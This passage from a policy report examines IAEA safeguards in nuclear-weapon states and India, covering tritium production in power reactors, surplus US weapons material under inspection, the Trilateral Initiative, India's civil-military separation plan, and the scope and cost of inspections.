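French critics objected as soon as they heard of the plan. FNME-CGT, the energy workers' federation of the CGT, one of France's largest unions, condemned it in *Faire l’électricité de France, pas la guerre !* (2024), which means roughly "make France's electricity, not war". A local anti-nuclear group said it was indignant at the military use of a power station (Collectif Loire Vienne Zéro nucléaire's *Civaux va travailler pour la défense nationale* (2024)). In the United States, opponents raised concerns about safety, leaks and the effect on nonproliferation, according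 to Electricity Forum's *TVA’s role in nuclear defense to grow*.

The United States and France have a good legal defense. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid them from making tritium for their own warheads or from using power stations to do so. France can add that its civil nuclear law still applies to Civaux.

EDF goes further and says the project involves no military production at the site. This is hard to accept because, although the CEA will extract the tritium elsewhere, the lithium turns into tritium inside EDF's reactors, and the CEA wants it for defence.

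Calder Hall was already making both electricity and plutonium for bombs in the 1950s, so critics exaggerate if they mean that Civaux and Watts Bar ended a clean separation between civilian and military reactors. Making tritium in power reactors is also a smaller step than making plutonium in them would be, because tritium mostly keeps existing warheads in service. That argument has been weaker for France since March 2026, because a larger arsenal needs tritium for additional warheads.

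The critics have a stronger case about the example the two countries set. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons put lithium rods in a power reactor and said the tritium was for fusion research. The IAEA would have no tritium accounts to check, and the state could cite Watts Bar and Civaux as precedents. The state would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb, and inspectors would be looking for those.

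## Surplus weapons material placed under inspection

While commercial reactors at Watts Bar and Civaux support weapons programmes, some military material has come under international inspection. Since 1994 the IAEA has inspected plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the United States once held for defence, most of it at government sites that used to be part of the weapons complex.

The amounts placed under inspection are modest. By 2020 the United States had put about 2.8 tonnes of plutonium under inspection at Savannah River in South Carolina, out of about 62 tonnes it had declared surplus. It also worked with Russia and the IAEA on a more ambitious plan, the Trilateral Initiative. Inspectors would have checked parts of dismantled warheads, and neither country could have withdrawn them. American and Russian scientists built a measuring device for the plan, but it never took effect.

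### Clinton's offer and what came of it

President Bill Clinton offered to place surplus weapons material under IAEA inspection in a September 1993 speech at the United Nations, according to *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards*, a conference paper. The IAEA had selected no American facilities for inspection since 1990 because it was short of money. The United States reimbursed it for the inspections that followed the offer, according to the DTIRP Treaty Information Center's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a Defense Department page.

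US officials wanted something to show at the IAEA's general conference in September 1994. That month the government put about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on the eligible list, and inspectors made their first visit (McGoldrick, 1995). The uranium was in "non-sensitive forms", so inspectors could measure it without learning anything about weapon design.

In March 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would remove about 200 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile, and said it would "never again be used to build a nuclear weapon." Governments were to decide within weeks whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and he presented the announcement as proof of American commitment to it. *Declarations, Verification, and Disposition Tracking* (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, 2024) gives the amounts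 as 38.2 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and 174 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Later additions, including lower-grade plutonium, brought the plutonium total to at least 61.9 tonnes.

Declaring material surplus did not put it under inspection. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Efforts to place excess military fissile materials under international controls* (1998) reports that in July 1998 the IAEA was inspecting 2 of the 50 tonnes of surplus plutonium. The government had offered another 15 tonnes for inspection in 1997. The remaining 33 tonnes, mostly metal in secret shapes, had to wait for the Trilateral Initiative.

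Inspections at Hanford and Rocky Flats had begun by September 1996, according to *Offering excess US fissile materials for IAEA safeguards*. The table lists the main sites.

| Site | Material | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | From September 1994, expected to end in 2005 |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | Under way by September 1996 |
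| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium (2 tonnes together with Hanford in 1998) | Under way by September 1996 |
| Lynchburg, Virginia | Highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan | Under way shortly before 2005 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | About 2.8 tonnes of plutonium | From the early 2000s, continuing in 2020 |

The Defense Department page describes the Savannah River material as highly enriched uranium, but engineers at the site describe plutonium.

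### Diluting the uranium

Highly enriched uranium is the easier of the two materials to get rid of, because a plant can dilute it into reactor fuel. Babcock and Wilcox had a facility for this at Lynchburg. Hibbs notes that the United States paid the IAEA to verify such work. The uranium that the United States brought out of Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire had never been part of the American arsenal.

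Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so inspectors can check dilution with a simple balance:

uranium-235 in the enriched uranium + uranium-235 in the added uranium = uranium-235 in the product

A 100 kg batch of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment contains 93 kg of uranium-235, or 3.7 significant quantities. Adding about 2,080 kg of natural uranium gives about 2,180 kg at 4.95 per cent, with 108 kg of uranium-235. If inspectors found only 100 kg of uranium-235 in the product, they would ask what had happened to the other 8 kg. The threshold for a significant quantity is three times as high for low-enriched uranium, so the product counts as only 1.4 significant quantities. To get bomb material back, a government would have to put the product through an enrichment plant.

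Plutonium is harder to make unusable in weapons, because weapon designers can use nearly any mixture of its isotopes. Mixing it with another substance makes it awkward to handle, but a chemical plant can separate it again. A government can burn it in a reactor, bury it or store it, and the United States has mostly stored it.

### The plutonium store at Savannah River

The K reactor at Savannah River made plutonium and tritium until 1988. The Department of Energy later turned the building into a store, mainly for plutonium from Rocky Flats, a weapons plant it was closing. *Proposed Verification Regime for the K-Area Material Storage Facility* (Puckett, Nicholas and colleagues, 1999) sets out how the IAEA might inspect it. Safety rules forbid opening shipping containers inside the store, so inspectors would have to measure the plutonium through its packaging, using gamma rays to identify the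 isotopes and neutrons to estimate the mass. Workers would then load five containers onto each pallet and fit electronic seals.

The United States and the IAEA began negotiating over part of the store in 2002. It became the only Department of Energy site under full inspection. *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact* (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine there. Each year inspectors ask for an average of 12 drums to go through a gamma detector and 14 through a neutron counter. Staff may have to move up to seven stacks of containers for a measurement, and they receive a radiation dose each time. Other work stops in parts of the building while inspectors are there. The main storage area has more than 250 remotely monitored seals, and staff replaced 73 of them in one year because of faults or weak batteries.

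Hasty and colleagues proposed measuring only four drums a year. They calculated that the IAEA would still be 99 per cent sure of having found a defective drum if 3 per cent of the drums were defective. A sample of four would have only about an 11 per cent chance of including one, so they must have combined measurements from many years. Older results are useful only if the seals show that nobody has touched the drums since. The engineers also wanted to remove 66 seals and monitor only the outer rows, which block access to the inner ones. Both changes would reduce workers' exposure to radiation but make the IAEA more dependent on fewer seals. Defects in 3 per cent of the drums could also involve a lot of plutonium, about 84 kg or ten significant quantities if the drums held equal amounts.

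Most of the plutonium at the site was outside this arrangement. Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group, obtained a government document that put the 2020 total at 11.5 tonnes, about four times the inspected amount.

The Department of Energy began mixing surplus plutonium with a substance nicknamed "stardust" and burying it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. In December 2016 the energy secretary announced talks with the IAEA on monitoring the dilution of up to six tonnes. The first shipment went out about six years later, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US begins shipping excess plutonium to WIPP for disposition* (2023) found no indication that the agency had become involved. Savannah River National Laboratory (2024) said its staff were helping to meet IAEA requirements during the work, but in May 2024 Allender and colleagues wrote that the monitoring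 rules were still under negotiation.

### Measuring an object that inspectors may not see

Inspectors at Savannah River can take ordinary measurements because the plutonium there is not in a secret form. The shape, mass and composition of a warhead's plutonium core are secret because they could help someone design a bomb, and under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty the nuclear-weapon states may not help other countries acquire one. Melting the cores down before inspection would remove the secrets, but Shea (2001) warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that this could delay inspection by decades.

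The United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to bring surplus weapons material under inspection. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, explains that each state would decide what to submit but could not withdraw it later, and that inspections would be compulsory. The existing voluntary offers met neither requirement, because they let a state choose what stays under inspection, and the IAEA inspects only when it has the money. They also call for full declarations and precise measurements, which the two states could not allow for secret objects.

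The technical group considered every measuring method it could think of and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Its answer was an "information barrier", a closed box that takes the full measurement and displays only whether the object passes agreed thresholds. The test at the Capenhurst enrichment plant had used the same idea for uranium in pipes. For plutonium, *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) lists three questions: whether the container holds any, whether it is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed minimum.

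Suppose Russia submits a container with a warhead core inside. The core has 4 kg of plutonium, 6 per cent of it plutonium-240, and both figures are secret. The parties have agreed that "weapons-grade" means less than 9 per cent plutonium-240 and that each container must hold more than 2 kg. (All these figures are invented for the example, except that 9 per cent is close to a limit the two countries used elsewhere.) The measurement goes as follows:

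1. A gamma-ray detector picks up rays at energies characteristic of plutonium. The first light turns green.
2. The computer compares the rays from plutonium-240 with those from plutonium-239 and works out that the share of plutonium-240 is 6 per cent. This is below 9, so the second light turns green.
3. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once. A neutron counter picks out these bursts, and from their rate the computer estimates that there are 240 g of plutonium-240. Total plutonium is therefore 240 g ÷ 0.06, or 4 kg. This is above 2 kg, so the third light turns green.

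The inspector sees only the lights, which show whether an item passed each test. A lead dummy would turn the first light red because it contains no plutonium. Plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel would pass the first test but fail the second, because too much of it, perhaps a quarter, is plutonium-240.

The thresholds protect the secret but also limit what inspectors learn. A core with 2.1 kg would have produced the same three green lights, so someone could remove nearly half the plutonium from this one and it would still pass. For 100 such containers, the IAEA could vouch for only 200 kg of the actual 400 kg. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* explains that the agency would therefore have to seal and monitor each container after the test. The green lights also don't prove that the plutonium came from a warhead. The Initiative left out a check for the properties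 of weapon components, which Shea describes as a possible further step.

Both sides also had to trust the device, which a host government would worry contained a hidden transmitter and the IAEA would worry contained a hidden program that turned the lights green whatever material was tested. Shea expected each device to be made in the country that would use it and certified by that country's security officials. The IAEA would then test it with plutonium samples, some known to pass and some known to fail. But a rigged device might work properly during the tests and give false results later, and Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task". The parties eventually agreed to design, build and test the equipment together.

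### Why the Initiative stopped

The three parties held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). By late 2001 they were on the ninth draft of a model agreement and were considering where to use it first, including at a new Russian storage facility at Mayak. In September 2002 the American and Russian governments declared that the study had fulfilled its mandate. They promised more talks, but Mayhew found that no three-way meeting followed.

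Scientists from the two countries carried on without the IAEA. They finished a prototype for plutonium and demonstrated it in 2009, and Russian security officials were satisfied that it protected their secrets. The IAEA never authenticated the device for its own use.

Mayhew blames politics and "bad luck on timing" for the Initiative's end. By the time the technical and legal work was nearly ready, the two governments had lost interest. Because they had called the Initiative a feasibility study, they could end it without breaking a commitment. He thinks the parties could have settled the remaining problems with more time.

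That is plausible, but there was still no method for uranium and no agreed source of money. Shea's 2001 account shows that the two states had not settled which material they would submit either. Cost alone is a poor explanation. One unofficial estimate put the IAEA's work at $10 million a year, or $200 million over 20 years, while the two governments expected to spend $8.6 billion on disposing of the plutonium.

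The parties also disagreed about what would make disposal irreversible. In related talks, American experts favoured sealing plutonium in glass with highly radioactive waste. Russian experts objected that this would be too easy to undo. The Americans replied that nobody would bother, because the United States had other plutonium in storage that was much easier to use. The reply was sensible but awkward for the Initiative, because the Americans were conceding that the United States could permanently lock up its surplus and still have plenty of plutonium for bombs.

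### Could the United States take the material back?

Under the draft trilateral agreement, plutonium would have stayed under monitoring until it was used up, diluted beyond recovery, replaced with material of equal amount and quality, or moved to another IAEA inspection regime. That agreement never came into force, so the store at Savannah River is under the voluntary offer, and the United States keeps its ordinary right to withdraw material after notice.

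The barrier to military use is a set of promises. In 1994 the US government told the IAEA that it would not remove the Oak Ridge uranium from safeguards for use in nuclear explosives, and Clinton's "never again" pledge covered all 200 tonnes. Like Britain's 1998 promise, these are statements of policy. They do not bind a later president, though abandoning them would damage American credibility with the countries they were meant to impress.

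The United States would gain little at present from taking back the inspected plutonium at Savannah River to make warheads. Allender and colleagues put the country's total plutonium stock at 99.5 tonnes in 1994. Subtracting the surplus declared since then leaves roughly 38 tonnes, more than 13 times the amount under inspection at Savannah River. A government that wanted more warheads would use those 38 tonnes first.

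### Surplus plutonium for reactor companies

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer plutonium to companies as fuel for new reactors. That October the department invited applications for 19.7 tonnes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) reports that about 7.1 tonnes of that plutonium is weapons-grade. A release from campaign groups, in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), describes all 19.7 tonnes as weapons-grade. The groups have demanded a public environmental review.

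The U.S. Department of Energy chose five companies to negotiate for surplus plutonium: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Talks began on 27 May 2026 and were continuing in late June, according to the department's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026). Three Democratic members of Congress had already objected that giving weapons-grade plutonium to private industry raises proliferation concerns, as Nuclear News' *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* (2026) reports.

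The published breakdown of the 19.7 tonnes gives the plutonium's form and grade but not its inspection status, so it is unclear whether the IAEA now inspects any of it. Yurman, in *Risks of DOE's Surplus Plutonium Program Assessed*, believes that the department means to hand over all the Savannah River plutonium, which would include the inspected part. But some of that plutonium may still be buried under the exception for South Carolina. The order more clearly affects plutonium that the IAEA was expecting to inspect. The department had planned to dilute another 34 tonnes and was negotiating for the IAEA to monitor the process, but most of that work has now stopped.

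The safeguards agreement will cover companies that receive plutonium. Yurman quotes the department's terms, under which every site that stores or processes the plutonium "will be added" to a list of facilities eligible for IAEA inspection. The IAEA would still have to select those sites for inspection. It would have good reason to inspect a new type of fuel factory that handles separated plutonium, especially if the United States again paid for the inspections.

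The gap in the American agreement's notice requirement could let inspected plutonium leave safeguards if the IAEA did not select the factory. The factory would be on the eligible list, so a truck could take plutonium there from Savannah River without a notice of withdrawal.

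## India's division of its reactors into civilian and military

India has nuclear weapons but has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Between 2005 and 2008 it agreed to open more of its power reactors to IAEA inspection, and in return foreign suppliers became free to sell it uranium and reactors. India chose which sites to open, much as the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty do. Unlike those states, it cannot withdraw a site from inspection simply by sending a notice.

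### The bargain of 2005 to 2008

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, other countries largely shut it out of nuclear trade. Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* describes a deal that President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh made in July 2005. Bush would seek changes to the American laws and international rules that restricted nuclear trade with India, and Singh would open more of India's nuclear complex to inspection. In their joint statement of 18 July, India said it would separate its civilian and military facilities in phases, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and voluntarily place them under its safeguards.

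This was much less than suppliers normally demanded. The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, explained that American law and international practice accepted only comprehensive safeguards as assurance that nuclear trade would not help a country make weapons. The administration seemed about to ask Congress to accept "a lower level of assurance". Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said in testimony that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in April 2006 that India had kept "complete freedom" to continue and expand its production of weapons material.

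In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules for nuclear sales, exempted India from the requirement for comprehensive safeguards. The United States and India signed a nuclear trade agreement the following month.

### Where India drew the line

India presented its separation plan on 2 March 2006, while Bush was in Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) explained that the weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power, which made purely civilian facilities hard to identify. The ministry called the division "solely an Indian determination" and said the government had considered each site's activities and location and the "national security significance" of its materials.

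The plan covered 22 power reactors, some of them unfinished, and offered 14 for inspection by 2014. The capacities in the table come from Rajaraman's *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (2008).

| Reactors | Number | Capacity (MW) | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from abroad | 6 | 2,620 | Inspected |
| Indian-built, offered | 8 | 1,760 | Inspected |
| Indian-built, kept back | 8 | 2,350 | Not inspected |

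According to the text of the plan in Outlook India, the share of capacity under inspection would rise from 19 to 65 per cent. This makes the concession look larger than it was, because the six foreign reactors, which make up 39 per cent of the capacity in the table, had to be under safeguards anyway. Two of those six were large Russian units still under construction. The eight Indian-built reactors that India agreed to open to inspection added 26 percentage points, and the eight it kept out of inspection were larger.

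The division splits some sites. At Tarapur, north of Mumbai, inspectors may visit two old American-built reactors but not the two larger Indian ones. At the Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad, India has listed particular plants, in some cases specifying the block.

India kept to its timetable. The IAEA's list of August 2020 shows that the last two of the 14 reactors, at Narora, came under safeguards in December 2014, and that India then added six more. The list includes 20 reactors and nine fuel plants or stores, but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The IAEA published a further addition in January 2023.

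At the start of December 2026, India had 24 operating power reactors, 16 of them on the list. Another listed reactor, Rajasthan 8, began its first chain reaction on 30 November, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). Once it enters service, inspected reactors will account for about three-quarters of the national operator's capacity.

That figure leaves out the most disputed reactor, the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam on the south-east coast, which a different state company runs. Like the Chinese reactors at Xiapu, it can make weapons-grade plutonium in a blanket of uranium around its core. Singh told the Parliament of India that breeder technology was still at the research stage and that he did not want to place "any encumbrances" on it. He promised to put future civilian breeders under safeguards, but India kept the right to decide which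 breeders were civilian.

Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, acknowledged that India could not put the breeder under safeguards because it had to maintain its "minimum credible deterrent", according to a South Asian Voices (2026) article on Pakistan's concerns. Some Indian experts say instead that the department wanted to protect its own design. That may also be true, but India's agreements with the IAEA already protect industrial secrets.

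### What India can take back

The safeguards agreement came into force on 11 May 2009. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), known as INFCIRC/754, lets India alone decide whether to list a facility, but India has little freedom beyond that. In paragraph 1, India promises not to use anything under the agreement for nuclear weapons or "any other military purpose". The voluntary offers of the five treaty states contain no such promise.

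Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it can no longer be used for relevant nuclear work. India therefore has no ordinary way to remove a working reactor from safeguards. Safeguards also apply to imported uranium, the plutonium that forms in it, and any later plutonium made with that material. Before India can send inspected fuel to an unlisted reprocessing plant, the IAEA must arrange inspection there, and the plant stays under safeguards while it holds the material. The American agreement has no such rule.

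Material can leave safeguards if India exports it to a place with suitable inspection, uses it up, dilutes it beyond recovery, or replaces it with an equivalent amount. Mixing it with other material does not free it. Suppose India blends 10 kg of inspected plutonium, 90 per cent of it in the forms that sustain a chain reaction, with 90 kg of uninspected plutonium at 60 per cent. The blend is 63 per cent. Paragraph 96 sets the minimum that must stay under inspection:

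10 kg × (0.90)² ÷ (0.63)² = 20.4 kg

The inspected amount roughly doubles because each kilogram of the blend is less useful for weapons than the original plutonium.

The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both sides agree to end it. The *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008), an Indian commentary, found that the text largely resembled agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons.

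The main uncertainty is what happens if foreign fuel stops arriving. According to the preamble, India accepted inspection on the basis that it would have reliable access to the world fuel market and help building a fuel reserve. If supplies fail, India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running. The agreement does not define these measures. They could mean burning India's own uranium in the inspected reactors, which would bring that uranium under safeguards too. A more worrying interpretation is that India could take the reactors out of inspection.

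The main text provides no such exit, and a preamble is a weak basis for one. But a future government might still try to leave, and the agreement has no arbitration clause. Disputes go to negotiation, and India may ask the IAEA's board to consider them. When a member of parliament asked in 2018 how India could leave safeguards in the national interest, the government answered that the agreement had "adequate provisions for termination" (India's Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018)). It did not mention that the provision for facilities requires the IAEA's consent. If India broke the agreement, it would also be more exposed to Security Council action than the five treaty states, because it has no veto there.

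### Does imported uranium help India make bombs?

Critics of the deal worried less that India would put imported uranium into bombs than that imports would free its own uranium for them. Rajaraman put India's uranium production at 250 to 300 tonnes a year. On his assumptions about output and fuel use, the 16 Indian-built reactors would need about 520 tonnes a year. If the eight inspected reactors switched to imports, demand for Indian uranium would fall by about 220 tonnes. India could then use its own uranium in the other eight reactors and in its weapons programme without causing any discrepancy in the IAEA's accounts.

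As at Calder Hall, an operator can get weapons-grade plutonium from a power reactor by removing the fuel early, but this takes a lot of uranium. Indian reactors normally produce about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne. To make weapons-grade plutonium, the operator removes the fuel after about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, so the reactor uses seven times as much fuel for the same electricity. Each tonne then yields about 0.9 kg of plutonium, so making 100 kg would take about 110 tonnes of uranium. Generating the same power would normally take 16 tonnes, so India would have to find about 95 tonnes more.

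In a July 2006 draft of *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues calculated that India could increase its plutonium production from about seven weapons' worth a year to between 40 and 50. The figures below are from that draft, except for the last column, which follows Rajaraman's later analysis.

| Source | Weapons-grade plutonium (kg a year) | Would imports help? |
|---|---|---|
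| Dhruva, a military production reactor | 20–25 | Hardly; it uses about 21 tonnes of uranium a year |
| The fast breeder | 130–140 | No; its blanket uses leftover depleted uranium |
| Uninspected power reactors | 60–100 | Yes |

Rajaraman was one of Mian's co-authors, but by 2008 he found the argument about freed uranium "not completely convincing". He expected production to rise from 32 to 167 kg a year, enough for about 33 warheads, whether or not India imported uranium, because nearly all the increase would come from the breeder. He doubted that India would use its power reactors to make more, since their machinery could not change fuel fast enough and 167 kg was already ample for its stated policy of minimal deterrence. If India wanted more, it could build another production reactor and leave it off the list.

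His analysis suggests that the exemption for the breeder mattered more than the uranium trade, but it does not refute the critics' argument. India's mines could barely supply the eight uninspected reactors even at normal rates, so without imports India would have had to choose sooner between electricity and weapons.

The Indian government replied that these decisions were India's to make. Singh had assured Parliament that the plan put no restrictions on the breeder programme. Similarly, paragraph 5 of the safeguards agreement bars the IAEA from hindering India's use of material that India produces independently of the agreement. This answers the charge that India might cheat, but the critics were objecting to what India could do without breaking the agreement.

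### Production since 2008

India's uranium imports have grown as expected. The country imported 18,842.6 tonnes between the 2008–09 and 2024–25 financial years, according to government figures in Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Annual electricity generation from imported fuel rose more than tenfold. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, confirms that the eight uninspected reactors run on Indian uranium.

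There is much less evidence that production of weapons plutonium rose with them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that India's weapons plutonium came mainly from small dedicated reactors, with a smaller amount from power stations. India closed one of its two dedicated reactors, CIRUS, in 2010, as the separation plan required. The breeder, due that year, did not start until 6 April 2026. On Rajaraman's figures, output from the dedicated reactors would have fallen to about 23 kg a year in the meantime. But India publishes nothing about its stocks, and outsiders cannot check how long fuel stays in the eight uninspected reactors.

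The breeder could now produce the increase he forecast. He allowed five years for its plutonium to become available, or until about 2031. South Asian Voices reports Pakistani fears that five such reactors could eventually make 700 kg a year, enough for 175 warheads. That is a worst case, because India says it wants the plutonium to fuel more breeders.

The plan also did not cover the plutonium in fuel that reactors had discharged before they came under safeguards. Rajaraman estimated the total from uninspected power reactors at about 13 tonnes by mid-2007, most of it probably still in used fuel. According to a study reported by Dawn, India's "strategic reserve" holds 5.1 tonnes of separated plutonium. This plutonium is reactor-grade but still usable in a bomb.

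The argument that imports free India's own uranium for weapons has weakened. India's reported reserves rose from 84,600 tonnes of uranium oxide in 2005 to 425,570 tonnes in December 2024. The ore is low-grade, but a government willing to pay for more mining would no longer need imports to free uranium for weapons.

Trade has still influenced which new reactors India classes as civilian. Since the deal, India has built four reactors of its own 700 MW design. It could have kept them all off the civilian list but put all four on it, which lets them burn imported uranium. The breeder runs on plutonium from India's own used fuel, so India did not have the same reason to open it to inspection.

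## What the nuclear agreements verify, what they cost and what they achieved

India has more facilities under IAEA safeguards than the five nuclear-weapon states combined. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 lists 16 in India and ten in the five states, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026). Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons and stayed out of the treaty, has ten.

The IAEA covers everything on India's list but selects very few facilities from the lists of the five nuclear-weapon states. The total across the five was ten in each year from 2022 to 2024. For 2025, the British regulator reported inspections at four facilities in Britain, one more than the IAEA listed there for 2024, though the two bodies may count differently.

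| State | What it offers | Who selects | Under safeguards, 2024 | How it can exit | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly all civilian plants, and some surplus military material | The IAEA | One plutonium store | By notice | Tritium from Watts Bar |
| United Kingdom | All civil plants, except for national security exclusions | The IAEA | One enrichment plant, two stores | By notice | Small withdrawals, mostly depleted uranium |
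| France | Sites the government picks | The IAEA | One fuel factory, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | By notice | Tritium planned at Civaux |
| Russia | Sites the government picks | The IAEA | One store | By notice | No withdrawals in 2022 or 2023 |
| China | Sites the government picks | The IAEA | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | By notice | Unexplained withdrawals; perhaps plutonium from Xiapu |
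| India | Sites the government picks | No selection; the whole list is covered | 11 power reactor facilities, three fuel factories, two stores | Only with the IAEA's agreement | Imports may free Indian uranium for weapons |

Offering more sites for inspection does not lead to more inspections. The IAEA routinely inspects one of the hundreds of sites the United States has listed, and inspects three of France's 17. The terms for withdrawing from an agreement depend more on what each government wanted. India needed foreign uranium and reactors, and gave up its freedom to withdraw to get them. The five treaty states already had access to nuclear trade.

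### What the yearly conclusion means

Each year the IAEA publishes its findings, worded differently for each type of agreement. The table summarises the *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). The additional protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information.

| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an additional protocol, evaluation finished | 74 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
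| Comprehensive, with an additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 62 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, without an additional protocol | 45 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Limited to particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Material, facilities and items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

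Only the conclusion in the top row covers a whole country. To reach it, the IAEA compares a state's accounts with inspection results, satellite images and other sources, and must find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to a June 2026 statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

Even the middle rows give only limited assurance. Iran is one of the 45 states in the third row. For 2023, the IAEA concluded that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful activities, but it said in the same document that it could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. The two findings are compatible because the IAEA had unanswered questions about places that Iran had never declared.

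The conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states is narrower still. It covers only the facilities the IAEA selected, which in Russia means a single store. It also does not distinguish material that stayed in place from material the state withdrew under the rules. Suppose a state has 1,000 kg of plutonium in a selected store. Over the year, it might leave all of it there, take out 5 grams for a laboratory, or give notice and take out 900 kg for warheads. The IAEA would publish the same sentence in all three cases. The sentence would be false only if the state took plutonium without giving the required notice.

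The statement also lists the states that withdrew nothing from their selected facilities, which narrows this down a little. For 2023 these were France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and Hiroshima for Global Peace quotes the same three names for 2022. China and the United States are missing in both years, presumably because each withdrew something. Any US withdrawal may have been harmless, since the first shipment of diluted surplus plutonium left Savannah River for burial at about that time. But the IAEA does not give a reason or an amount for either country.

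A reader could easily misunderstand this sentence, as the British entry shows. Britain's own notices for 2022 and 2023 list dozens of withdrawals, including 43.85 grams of plutonium, yet the IAEA reported none for either year. Both accounts can be correct, because the IAEA's sentence covers only selected facilities and the British material could have come from others. Without the British notices, an outsider could not tell that anything had left safeguards in Britain.

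### How much effort the inspections take

The best overall figures on inspection in nuclear-weapon states date from 1986. That year, according to von Baeckmann, the IAEA spent about 900 person-days inspecting in four of the five states and about 7,400 in the rest of the world, so the four accounted for about 11 per cent of the total. Inspectors visited nine facilities in those four states and spent an average of about 100 person-days on each.

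More recent figures are incomplete. Inspections took about 20 person-days at each inspected French plant in 2024, and Britain received 37 inspections that year. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. The ten facilities in the five states make up less than 1 per cent of those places.

Counting facilities understates what the IAEA covers, however, because those ten sites hold most of the separated plutonium under its safeguards. They are well chosen for watching the most dangerous civilian material, but far too few to spread the burden of inspection evenly among companies.

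Hibbs reports that soon after 1993 the IAEA calculated internally that putting all civilian nuclear activities in the five states under safeguards would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, estimated that covering all nuclear material at about 875 locations in eight countries (the five plus India, Pakistan and Israel) would take 35,000 person-days a year, when the IAEA's existing work took 8,200. The total is high because there are so many sites, not because Brookhaven assumed especially heavy inspection. The estimate averages 40 person-days per location, well below the 1986 average for the few sites the IAEA then inspected.

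### Why these inspections are the first to go

The IAEA's member states have refused for long periods to let its regular budget grow. When money ran short, the IAEA usually cut inspections under the voluntary offers first, according to Carlson and colleagues.

This is legally the easy choice, because the IAEA can drop an American reactor from its programme without breaking any commitment but cannot do that with a Japanese one. A comprehensive agreement, such as Japan's, gives the IAEA a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Von Baeckmann points out that the American and Soviet agreements mention only a right. The French and British agreements mention an obligation too, but in practice the IAEA still decides how many facilities to select.

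Finding that plutonium was missing would also matter less in the United States, whose military already has tonnes of it. An inspector is therefore more useful in Japan, which has no nuclear weapons.

The budget is still under pressure. The IAEA spent €161.8 million from its regular budget and €28.4 million from voluntary contributions on nuclear verification in 2023. In its statement for that year, it complained that the number of facilities and the amount of material under safeguards had grown faster than its funds. Closing old reactors does not help the budget much at first, because the IAEA must keep checking a closed plant until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned.

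A nuclear-weapon state can get round the shortage by paying for its own inspections, as the United States did with its surplus weapons material. In June 2013, a member of the IAEA's board objected that relying on such payments put the "principles of impartiality and independence" at risk. The same few rich countries, several with nuclear weapons, supply most of the extra money. A nuclear-weapon state whose inspections depend on its own payments can also end them by ceasing to pay. Hibbs suggests that the IAEA might instead charge members according to how much inspection each requires. Some developing countries would resist, because safeguards on their territory already cost more than they pay in.

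### What the IAEA gets for its money

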